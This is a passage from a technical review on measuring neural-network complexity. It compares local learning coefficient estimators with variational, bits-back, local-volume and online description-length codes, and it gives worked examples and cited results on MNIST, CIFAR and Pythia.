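For a purely linear loss with gradient g, Cai calculates that the estimate is −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which is negative even though an LLC cannot be. At the Pythia settings this equals −3·‖g‖², so a gradient of length 10 would lower the estimate by 300. At a real checkpoint the loss has both slope and curvature, and both affect the estimate. The estimate can therefore rise as the slope shrinks during training, even if the degeneracy of the landscape stays the same.

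One remedy is to estimate λ from the variance of the sampled losses, which avoids subtracting a reference loss. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² gives λ. Toru Imai proposed such an estimator in 2019. Small batches inflate the estimate, because two batches give different losses even for identical weights, and this difference adds to the variance. In a toy problem that Cai used, the true coefficient was 1/2 but the uncorrected estimate was 6.8. Cai's correction evaluates the same weights on several independent batches, measures how much the losses differ and subtracts that contribution, which lowered the estimate to 0.58.

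Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and applied several estimators to the same sampled weights. The averages were:

| Epoch | Training loss | Standard λ̂ | λ̂ relative to the lowest sampled loss | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

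The standard estimate was negative for the first eight epochs and then rose. Changing only the reference loss turned the rise into a steady fall. Once corrected for batch noise, the variance fell and then rose again, a reversal that the noise had hidden in the uncorrected figures. The correction doesn't remove the effect of the slope, which raises the variance-based estimate by as much as it lowers the standard one. Cai therefore treats all these numbers as readings at a particular scale, not as values of the LLC.

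Batch noise harms the standard estimator less because it averages out over the chain. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step, and the two agreed on a small network for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. An error in the reference loss does not average out, and the estimator multiplies it by nβ. For Pythia, an error of 0.01 nats would change the estimate by 0.3, which is one advantage of a low inverse temperature. With the nβ of 10,000 that Cai used in the toy problem, the same error would change the estimate by 100.

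### Temperature as resolution

Urdshals and colleagues found that the choice of nβ affects the estimate in practice, although in theory the factor nβ in the formula should cancel its effect on the samples. They couldn't get stable estimates at the theoretically preferred β = 1/log n.

Chen and Murfet interpret the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial". Features of the landscape that change the loss by much less than 1/(nβ) hardly affect which weights the sampler visits. At nβ = 30 that threshold is about 0.03 nats, and raising nβ lets finer features affect the sampling. In the quadratic formula, the resolution depends on the ratio γ/(nβ), so multiplying both settings by ten would leave it unchanged, while raising nβ alone would let shallower directions contribute to the estimate.

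On this reading, an estimate at a coarse resolution describes a simplified landscape and may differ from λ. This could be an advantage for predicting compression at a finite loss tolerance. At the Pythia settings, for example, the estimate is higher for the very narrow valley than for the round bowl, which matches the sizes of their low-loss regions at ε = 0.01. But an experiment using such estimates tests a link between compressibility and the landscape at one scale, not in the limit that defines λ.

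Defenders of the method usually argue that comparisons remain meaningful as long as the settings stay fixed. Lau and colleagues took this approach with ResNet-18, an image network whose true coefficient is unknown. They chose the sampler settings once for each group of experiments and trained networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. Researchers expect these changes to favour simpler solutions, so the estimates changed as a complexity measure should.

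Keeping the estimator's settings fixed cancels error that is the same for every network, but not error that varies with slope, curvature or degeneracy, all of which can change during training. Large differences between similar networks are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, and estimates from late checkpoints are more trustworthy than those from early ones. For this reason, Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints of only one model at a time, and they hypothesize that temperature effects don't distort those comparisons. They also present their compression measurements as an independent check on the estimates, since no true value is available for models of that size.

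## What do variational and bits-back codes measure?

The code in Urdshals and colleagues' theorem uses a list of distributions that nobody can construct. A variational code replaces the list with a probability distribution over weights, which gradient descent can adjust, so researchers can calculate the code's length for a real network. The length covers both the weights and the labels. In principle, researchers can determine the LLC from this length, but the usual simplifications can obscure it.

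### The bits-back argument

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the idea to Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied it to neural networks three years later. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a learning algorithm and a prior distribution over the weights. The learning algorithm produces a distribution q over the weights instead of a single setting, usually a mean and a variance for each weight. The transmission then works as follows:

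1. The sender draws a precise value for every weight from q, using a string of random bits to make the choice.
2. The sender transmits these values with the code that corresponds to the prior.
3. The sender transmits the labels, encoded with the network that has these weights.
4. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels.
5. The receiver, who now has all the training data, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same q.
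6. From q and the transmitted weights, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 1.

The receiver also gets those bits. They could be a compressed file that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, so the sender subtracts their number from the code length.

Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01. If the sender states the weight to 20 binary places, the message takes 21.5 bits on average and the receiver recovers 15.4 of them, for a net length of 6.1 bits. With 40 binary places, the message takes 41.5 bits and the receiver recovers 35.4, so the net length is the same. The precision of the transmitted value cancels out, but the width of q still affects the net length, and doubling it shortens the net length by about one bit.

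The average net cost of the weights is the KL divergence from q to the prior, so the total length is

KL(q‖prior) + expected cost of the labels under q.

A wide q reduces the number of bits needed to encode the weights but makes the predictions noisy, which usually increases the number of bits needed to encode the labels. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior distribution, in which case it adds no bits to the code.

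### The ideal code contains the coefficient

The best q is the Bayesian posterior, which weights each setting by its prior density times the probability it gives to the labels. To see why, let Z be the Bayesian evidence, the average probability of the labels over the prior. Rearranging the logarithms turns the code length into

−log Z + KL(q‖posterior).

The second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior. Blier and Ollivier state the same result as a bound, that a variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian code. The minimum, −log Z, is the Bayesian free energy, whose leading terms are n·L + λ log n.

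An experimenter with access to the exact posterior could therefore measure λ from code lengths alone. When the multiplicity is 1, doubling the dataset would lengthen the code by the bits needed to encode the new labels plus about λ bits. Nearly all of those λ bits would be used to encode the weights. Noise in the weights adds only about λ nats to the code for the labels, however large n is, because the average excess loss is λ/n per data point.

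### Independent weights on a slanted valley

A posterior over a million weights is too complicated to write down. Hinton and van Camp restricted q to independent Gaussians, with one mean and one variance per weight, and this is still a common choice. Allowing correlations among a million weights would add about 500 billion covariances.

The slanted valley, (w1 − √2·w2)², shows what independence costs. Give both weights a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let q have standard deviations s1 and s2. Its means should be 0, since any other choice adds to the length. The two weights vary independently, so their contributions to the average loss add up, and n data points cost an extra n(s1² + 2·s2²) nats. The total length in nats is

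−ln s1 − ln s2 + (s1² + s2²)/2 − 1 + n(s1² + 2·s2²).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives s1² = 1/(1 + 2n) and s2² = 1/(1 + 4n). The minimum is

½ ln(1 + 2n) + ½ ln(1 + 4n), or about ln n + 1.04.

The exact posterior gives ½ ln(1 + 6n), or about ½ ln n + 0.90. In bits:

| n | Independent Gaussians | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.4 | 11.3 |

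Each doubling of the data adds one bit to the first code and half a bit to the second. Estimating the coefficient from the first code would therefore give 1, the value for a regular model with two weights, instead of the true 1/2. At n = 10,000, the independent code confines w1 to within about 0.007 of zero. w1 could vary over its whole range along the valley if w2 varied with it, but the code treats the two weights as independent and so cannot represent this joint variation.

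The same calculation for any quadratic loss gives a code length of ½ Σ ln(1 + n·h_ii), where h_ii is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i alone. For large n, each weight that affects the loss by itself therefore adds about ½ ln n, regardless of how many combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss. If all d weights affect the loss individually, the code length grows as (d/2) ln n.

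The Gaussian shape causes less error than the independence assumption. For w⁴, the best Gaussian gives a code length that grows as ¼ log n, which matches the LLC. For w1²·w2², it can leave one weight at its prior and narrow the other, which gives the correct ½ log n and misses only the smaller multiplicity term. A Gaussian does worse when the valley is curved, as it is for the loss (w1·w2 − 1)² near the point (1, 1). A Gaussian with correlations can point along this valley but must be short enough to stay inside it, so the code length grows as ¾ log n. Rescaling the weights on either side of a unit moves a network along a similar curve.

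A code that treats weights as independent suits some networks better than others. If a unit has no outgoing connections, each of its incoming weights can vary independently without changing the network's output. Variational training with such a code therefore favours networks with unused units. The resulting code length describes the network that variational training produces, which may differ from the one ordinary training would find. Blier and Ollivier used independent Gaussians and obtained much longer codes than with the online method.

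Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had better results with a prior that encourages pruning. They trained small classifiers to predict the part of speech of 950,000 words from a language model's internal representations. Their variational codes were 6% to 15% shorter than their online codes. They also replaced the real tags with random ones, using the same tag for every occurrence of a word, so that a classifier could only memorize them. On the lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer (267,000 bits against 163,000). A variational code can therefore distinguish tags that follow a rule from tags that must be memorized, even when accuracy cannot and even if the code's growth rate is of little use for estimating λ.

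The prior matters as well as q. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives a guarantee about test performance from a Gaussian around the trained weights and a fixed prior that is equally wide in every direction. At the scale of neural networks, the guarantee is vacuous unless "the curvature spectrum is nearly flat across all parameters".

### Measuring the volume directly

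The distribution q can also take the shape of the low-loss region. If q is the prior restricted to a region, KL(q‖prior) is −log₂ of the region's share of the prior probability. A region with a thousandth of the prior probability takes about 10 bits, whether it is round, slanted or curved.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated this share, which they call the local volume, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their prior is the distribution used to initialize the weights before training, so the local volume is the probability that an untrained network would behave like the trained one.

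They count a network as behaving like the trained one if the two networks' predictions differ by less than a cutoff, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats on held-out inputs. This comparison needs no labels, and the difference is always zero at the trained weights, even if training has not reached a minimum of the loss. The neighbourhood must also be star-shaped, meaning that the difference stays below the cutoff along the straight line from the trained weights to any point in the neighbourhood.

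The star shape reduces the problem to measuring distances:

1. Pick a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Use binary search to find the distance r at which the predictions reach the cutoff.
3. Repeat for many directions, average r^N, where N is the number of weights, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

This gives an ordinary volume, which can be infinite because weights connected to pixels that are blank in every test image can change without limit. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace r^N with an integral of the prior density along the line.

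### Why the estimate is usually too small

The average in step 3 is correct over infinitely many directions, but with a realistic number it will almost certainly be far too low. In a network with a million weights, a line 1% longer than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. The longest sampled line therefore determines the result, and the sample is unlikely to include any of the few directions that contain most of the volume.

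In a high-dimensional ellipsoid with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 0.1, nearly every random line from the center reaches the surface at a distance of about 0.14. A ball with the same volume has a radius of 0.32. A volume estimate based on the distances along random lines is therefore too small by a factor of 2.2 per dimension, which makes the description 1.2 bits per weight too long.

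Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating it by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k, and even a factor of 10^100 would be negligible for numbers this extreme. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound on the volume and prefer the version of the method that gives the largest estimate.

Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound with a preconditioner, which samples flatter directions more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. For an ellipsoid, using the full matrix of second derivatives as the preconditioner would give the exact volume. But on a classifier with 4,810 weights, the full matrix did hardly better than no preconditioner. Using only its diagonal helped a great deal, which they found surprising and did not fully explain. For larger networks, they build the preconditioner from the running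 averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores.

The star shape can also make the volume too small, because it leaves out any part of a curved valley that lies behind a bend.

### Overfitting and training

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that, of two networks with low training loss, the one that generalizes better would have the larger local volume. To test this, they trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, with and without an additional objective that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. The "poisoned" network, trained with this objective, still reached a low training loss but generalized worse.

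By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume and therefore the longer description. The difference appeared with and without the preconditioner. It also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured behaviour on clean training images, where the two networks performed equally well, so the measurement did not require the poisoned images. For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order changed at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison images began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poisoning at first slowed learning, which would have kept the network's description shorter.

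This study directly compares description lengths at similar training loss, which few others do. But it covers only one architecture and one artificial way of causing overfitting, and it compares lower bounds whose errors could differ between the two networks.

The local volume of the language model Pythia-31M also fell during training. After a rapid early drop, the decline was smooth and roughly exponential.

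Later results were less encouraging. EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose work, trained small networks on modular addition and again found that volumes generally fell. But among networks with similar volumes, those with GELU activations grokked (began to generalize long after fitting the training data) more often than those with ReLU activations. EleutherAI also tried using local volume to detect deliberately misaligned models and anomalous inputs. This worked less well than other methods, and EleutherAI stopped pursuing this line of research.

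### A billion bits and a coefficient in the hundreds

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network like Pythia-31M at random is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight, which is more than it would take to write out every weight as a 32-bit number. Urdshals and colleagues report estimated LLCs in the hundreds for Pythia models. With λ̂ = 300 and a million data points, λ̂ log n is about 6,000 bits, which is 200,000 times smaller than the description length from Scherlis and Belrose's estimate.

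The two figures measure different parts of the volume law. When the multiplicity is 1,

−log V(ε) = λ log(1/ε) − log c.

The local volume includes both terms, while the LLC is only the coefficient in the first. Scherlis and Belrose also make this distinction. They want to know the volume itself at a range of cutoffs and compare it between unrelated networks.

The constant c can account for almost all of the total code length. At a minimum of the loss, a model with 31 million weights can have an exponent of at most N/2, or 15.5 million. Even with that exponent, the first term would be only 103 million bits at a cutoff of 0.01, less than a tenth of the total. The other 1.1 billion bits, about 35 per weight, would come from the constant.

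Several things contribute to a constant of this size, and none of them needs to affect λ. Weights that have grown during training lie in the tails of the initial distribution, and a weight five standard deviations from zero takes 18 bits before the sender specifies it with any precision. High curvature makes the region narrow at every cutoff. The method also tends to understate volume, which adds more bits.

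Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff, which should in principle reveal the exponent. For Pythia-31M, the volume shrank with an exponent consistent with N/2, the value for a regular model. They suggest two explanations. Comparing predictions may give a less degenerate landscape than the training loss does, and the Gaussian prior limits how far flat directions can extend.

This result could also be an artifact of the estimator. Along almost any straight line from the trained weights, the difference in predictions starts out quadratic, so the distance r grows as √ε and r^N grows as ε^(N/2), whatever the true exponent is. Lines that run along a valley would show a lower exponent, but a thousand random directions in 31 million dimensions will almost certainly include none of them. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence against a low LLC.

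For the same reasons, the poisoning result supports a link between overfitting and description length at a particular tolerance, but it does not show that the poisoned network had a higher LLC.

### A prior that adapts to the weights

The other way to shorten a variational code is to improve the prior. Hinton and van Camp pointed out that a single Gaussian describes weights badly if some lie near 0 and others near 1. In 1992 Nowlan and Hinton had proposed a mixture of several Gaussians whose positions, widths and proportions change during training. Hinton and van Camp extended this method to weights drawn from a distribution. They did not count the bits needed to send the mixture itself, which has few parameters.

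An adaptive prior can make the code shorter than λ log n. If half the weights are 0 and half are 1, the prior can have a narrow peak at each value, and the sender needs only one bit per weight to specify the peak, however large n is. The free-energy formula does not cover this case because it assumes a prior fixed before the data arrive.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. They prove that the minimum length of a variational code with an adaptive mixture prior can match that of the best two-part code of any kind, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This result holds in the limit of unlimited model size.

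The proof constructs a transformer that works as a general-purpose computer. Extra tokens placed before the input store the program, and the other weights interpret it. All layers share the same weights, so adding layers doesn't lengthen the description. Token positions that the program leaves empty keep their prior distribution, so by the bits-back argument they add nothing to the description length. The description length of the whole network is therefore the length of the program plus a constant.

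The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, and training may not find it. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained transformers from random weights, with and without the variational objective. They also started one from weights that they had generated from a hand-written program. All three classified the training strings perfectly, but their results on other strings, which tested generalization to new lengths, were very different:

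| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| From a program | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The network with the general rule had the shortest code, so the objective ranked the solutions correctly. But training from random weights missed a solution whose weights took about 3,200 times fewer bits. The 2.8 million bits are an upper bound on the complexity of the network that training found. That network generalized badly, so it may really be complex, but an unknown part of the figure could come from a poorly fitted q and prior.

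To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues studied a simpler case, a two-layer network that learns to copy its input. Training from random weights again gave a much longer code than a hand-built solution did. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, but the trained network's prior had collapsed into a single peak and could no longer encode clustered weights in few bits. They suggest that future work try optimization methods that discourage this collapse, or a different family of codes.

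## What do online codes measure?

An online code needs no distribution over the weights, because the sender transmits only labels and the receiver rebuilds the network from them. For a classifier of photographs, the steps are:

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, initial weights, a training procedure and a seed for its random choices. Both already have the photographs.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels with a uniform code, at 3.32 bits per label for ten classes.
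3. Both train the network on all the labels transmitted so far. Their copies come out identical because the procedure and seed are the same.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this network, and the receiver decodes the block with the other copy.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.
6. Both train a final network on the whole dataset.

The network that encodes a label has never trained on it, so the code length is a sum of test losses. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier encoded the first 10 labels with the uniform code, then retrained on the first 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels. The 13 resulting networks encoded the other 49,990 labels.

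The online code length is the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on each new block against the number of labels already sent. Online regret is this length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network. It equals the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The biased coin from the first section shows how an online code uses extra bits to learn a model instead of sending it. Suppose both sides estimate the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) after each flip, and 900 of 1,000 flips come up heads. The online code takes 474.4 bits. The final estimate would have encoded the same flips in 469.0 bits, so the regret is 5.4 bits. The sender never transmits the 90%. The receiver learns it from the flips, which take slightly more bits to encode than if both sides had known the bias. With 2,000 flips and the same share of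 heads, the regret rises by half a bit, to 5.9 bits. The learning coefficient is also 1/2, because the coin model is regular and has one weight.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier measured the lengths of online and variational codes for the same image labels, choosing the best network for each code separately. The lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST (60,000 labels) | CIFAR-10 (50,000 labels) |
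|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Online, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The online code was about one-sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. (One table in the paper gives the variational MNIST length as 22.2 instead of 24.1.) The networks used for the online codes also predicted better, with test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. The theory of regular models gives no reason to expect such a gap, since online, Bayesian and two-part codes for those models all have a redundancy of about (d/2) log n. Blier and Ollivier did not determine the cause. The independent Gaussians in their variational code probably contributed, for the reasons illustrated by the slanted valley.

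The last row of the table comes from an attempt to fix a weakness of online codes. A large network trained on a few dozen labels overfits and makes confident mistakes, which take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 1,000 labels before it beat the uniform code on new labels, and about 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of the uniform code. A sender can avoid most of these extra bits by encoding each block with whichever of several models predicts it best and telling the receiver which model it used.

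Switching between copies of a single network stopped after different amounts of training worked almost as well as switching between architectures, giving a length of 34,900 bits. The final test accuracy was the same with and without switching, so about 10,400 of the original 45,300 bits came from overfitting early in the sequence and don't measure anything about the final network.

### From excess loss to the learning coefficient

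An ideal Bayesian learner predicts each label by averaging over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The probabilities it gives to successive labels multiply to the Bayesian evidence, so its online code length is exactly the free energy. This averages n·L + λ log n to leading order, where L is the lowest achievable loss and λ is the learning coefficient. The learner's average online regret, which is its code length beyond n·L, is therefore λ log n to leading order.

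The expected cost of the next label is the amount by which the free energy grows when the dataset goes from k to k + 1 examples. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* uses this difference to derive the learner's average excess loss:

λ log(k + 1) − λ log k ≈ λ/k.

With λ = 100, the excess loss λ/k is 0.1 nats after 1,000 examples and 0.01 nats after 10,000. Adding up λ/k over n examples gives about λ log n, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is close to log n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) gives a version that includes the multiplicity m, which lowers the excess loss by (m − 1)/(k log k). Those reductions add up to the (m − 1) log log n term in the free energy.

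An experimenter with such a learner could estimate λ from the learning curve by multiplying the excess loss after k examples by k, for any large k. Another way is to double the dataset and count the bits this adds to the sum of excess losses, as with the coin. Both methods measure excess loss relative to L, whereas online regret is measured relative to the final network's loss on its own training labels. In a regular model with d weights, fitting the training data lowers the total training loss by about d/2 nats on average. This reduction doesn't grow with n, so it doesn't change how fast regret grows, but in a network that memorizes its labels, the reduction can grow in proportion to n.

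### Learning curves that follow a power law

Many real learning curves fall more slowly than λ/k. Suppose the excess loss after k examples is k^(−0.3) nats. The sum over n examples is then about n^0.7/0.7 nats, from the integral of k^(−0.3). Multiplying the excess loss by k gives k^0.7, so the fitted coefficient depends on where along the curve the experimenter fits it:

| Examples | Excess loss (nats) | Sum of excess losses (bits) | Fitted λ |
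|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 259 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0158 | 32,700 | 15,800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0020 | 4,110,000 | 2,000,000 |

No constant λ fits this curve. If λ stayed at 126, the sum would grow by about 1,260 bits between a thousand and a million examples, but it grows by about 32,400. Each doubling of the data multiplies the sum by 1.62, whereas a constant λ would add a fixed number of bits.

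The problem remains when we measure the area above the final loss instead of the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown. For this curve, that area is 30% of the sum in the table and also grows as n^0.7. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that when the excess loss falls with exponent β, the area above the final loss grows as n^(1−β).

Language models have learning curves of this type. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes power laws that fit their test loss well over several orders of magnitude of data and model size. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from two properties of text: how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context lengthens, and how much data a model needs to detect correlations at longer distances. The loss of trained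 models fell at a rate consistent with the prediction. The exponent of 0.3 in the table is only an illustration, and a smaller exponent would make the sum grow faster. A λ of 300, similar to the estimates for Pythia, would give about 9,000 bits at a billion examples, compared with 4.1 million in the table.

These curves are compatible with the asymptotic theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the power laws hold over large but finite ranges and treats them as local empirical models. A network of fixed size can't follow a power law forever, because λ is at most half the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the fitted λ in the example would reach that bound at about 2.7 trillion examples. Language models are also not Bayesian learners, so λ/k need not describe them even in the limit. But wherever the power law holds, an online code can't be used to estimate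 a fixed λ.

One possible explanation for the rising fitted λ comes from learning theory. A learner that minimizes total code length moves to more complex solutions as it gets more data, as in the earlier switch from minimum A to minimum B. If a language model passes through many such solutions, each with a lower loss and a higher coefficient, the fitted λ would keep increasing.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a small version of this idea. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark was a better clue, but using it required memorizing many arbitrary patterns. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each solution with a block-wise online code and calculated which solution would give the shortest total description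 length at each dataset size. As the training set grew, the networks switched features in the predicted order. The experiment supports the switching account for a task with a few known solutions. Nobody has identified a comparable sequence behind the learning curve of a language model.

### Is regret the description length of the weights?

After decoding an online code, the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Blier and Ollivier therefore interpret the regret as the information the weights contain about the data. But every bit of the message encodes a label, so it isn't obvious which description of the weights the regret corresponds to.

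Yang and colleagues, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026), proved one answer. Keep the training inputs fixed, draw their labels afresh from the true distribution, and train a network. Repeating this many times gives a probability distribution over trained weights, and therefore a code for them. If training is deterministic, the theorem gives

expected regret ≥ expected code length of the trained weights + expected redundancy of the online code.

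If training is random, bits-back coding recovers the random bits, and the first term on the right becomes the net length.

The theorem assumes that the network gives the actual training labels at least as high a probability as a hypothetical observer would. This observer sees only the trained weights and the inputs, but knows the true distribution of labels and how training works. The assumption fails for a network that underfits, because it gives the labels a low probability. It also fails under strong memorization, when the weights nearly identify the labels and the observer is almost certain of them. Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when a network nearly fits its training data and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. They can't check it directly, because nobody can calculate the distribution over trained weights for a real network.

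The description length in the theorem is also very different from the size of a compressed file, because its code relies on knowing the true distribution of labels and the weights that training would produce from every possible set of labels. With the inputs and the seed fixed, the labels determine the weights, so describing the weights can't take more bits on average than describing the labels under their true distribution. If each photograph has only one possible label, training always produces the same weights, and describing them takes zero bits. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network with low regret will still perform well after its weights are coarsely rounded or pruned.

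### Which final loss to subtract

Regret counts memorized labels as information in the weights. Suppose the CIFAR-10 labels were random. Blier and Ollivier prove that, except with small probability, no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits, so an online code would take at least about 166,000 bits. A network that memorized all the labels would have a final training loss near zero, so its regret would also be at least about 166,000 bits.

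*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning. This measure, excess description length, is the online code length minus n times the final network's test loss. It counts only learning that generalizes, so it is about zero for random labels, where training doesn't improve predictions on new examples. An older measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts n times the lowest achievable loss, which is usually unknown.

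The two definitions imply a simple identity:

regret per label = (test loss − training loss) + excess description length per label.

Suppose an online code averages 0.95 bits per label, and the final network has a loss of 0.05 bits on training data and 0.45 on test data. The regret is 0.90 bits per label, of which 0.40 is the generalization gap and 0.50 is excess description length.

Yang and colleagues tested whether regret predicts the generalization gap. They trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and sample. Each online code had up to 40 blocks, and training on each block continued from the previous network. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An estimate of the information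 that the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in classification error.

Correlations were also above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Three of these networks had negative regret. Excessive weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%, so they were far outside the theorem's conditions.

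By the identity, the gap in loss is one of the two parts of the regret, so some of the correlation between the gap and the regret is built in. The other complexity measures in the comparison had no such advantage. The high correlation therefore isn't independent evidence that simpler weights generalize better. Excess description length would be a fairer predictor for testing that claim, since it leaves the gap out. Regret is still useful in practice for estimating the gap without a separate test set, because each block serves as test data before the network trains on it.

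### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues start from a two-part code with a limit on computing time. Among all programs that can model a dataset within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the encoded data. They call the length of this program the dataset's epiplexity, and the expected length of the encoded data its time-bounded entropy. A string of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program models it as well as any other.

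Finzi and colleagues can't search over all programs, so they train neural networks instead. Their quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between the learning curve and the final loss when the network sees each training example only once. They say this estimate isn't rigorous, for two reasons. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference needn't be an upper bound. And even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may exceed the time limit.

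A requential code describes the network without also encoding a particular dataset. A teacher network generates synthetic examples, and a student network trains on them. Because the sender can transmit any sample from the teacher, each example takes only about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, plus a small overhead. The receiver repeats the student's training to obtain its weights. The quick estimate, which is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, was typically several times larger than the requential length, although the two generally agreed on which datasets had more structure. The quick estimate can therefore considerably overstate the number of bits needed to send a comparable network.

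Measured with the requential code, web text had higher epiplexity than chess games or small images. The images contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail. Epiplexity is thus a property of a dataset and a computing budget, and a network's learning curve is only a way to estimate it.

### Scoring a procedure or a point

An online code measures a learning procedure rather than the single point in weight space that the LLC describes. In the CIFAR-10 code, 13 earlier networks encode the labels. The final network, whose LLC a researcher would estimate, encodes none of them and affects the regret only through its loss, which is subtracted from the code length.

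The regret can therefore change greatly while the LLC stays the same. If the sender and receiver start with the finished weights instead of random ones, the network has nothing left to learn, so the learning curve is flat and the regret is close to zero. The LLC at those weights is unchanged. Changes to the training procedure can also alter the regret without altering the endpoint. Donoway and colleagues give the example of an aggressive learning rate, which might lower the final test loss but make the early predictions worse. They consider this dependence on the procedure desirable, because procedures differ in how efficiently they learn from data.

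*Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (Ohzeki, 2026) proposes a coefficient that would also describe a procedure. Running a noisy training algorithm many times for a fixed number of steps gives a distribution of final weights. If this distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior for some smooth effective loss, Watanabe's theory applies to that loss and yields a coefficient λ_R. Here R stands for the algorithm, its settings and the training time. The free energy then contains λ_R log n in place of λ log n. For a fixed type of model, Ohzeki identifies this term with the structural part of a time-limited description length.

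The coefficient λ_R could rise or fall during training. Ohzeki suggests estimating it by running an LLC sampler around many endpoints of the same procedure. The assumption about the distribution of endpoints is not a theorem for training algorithms in general, and the paper contains no experiments. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured both an online code and the LLC on the same networks.

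## Does a lower coefficient mean that weights can be rounded or pruned further?

A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weight space has low loss, at least for small tolerances. Whether a compression method can use that space depends on the space's shape as well as its volume. Rounding and pruning usually treat weights, or groups of weights, one at a time, so they can miss compression that requires changing several weights together.

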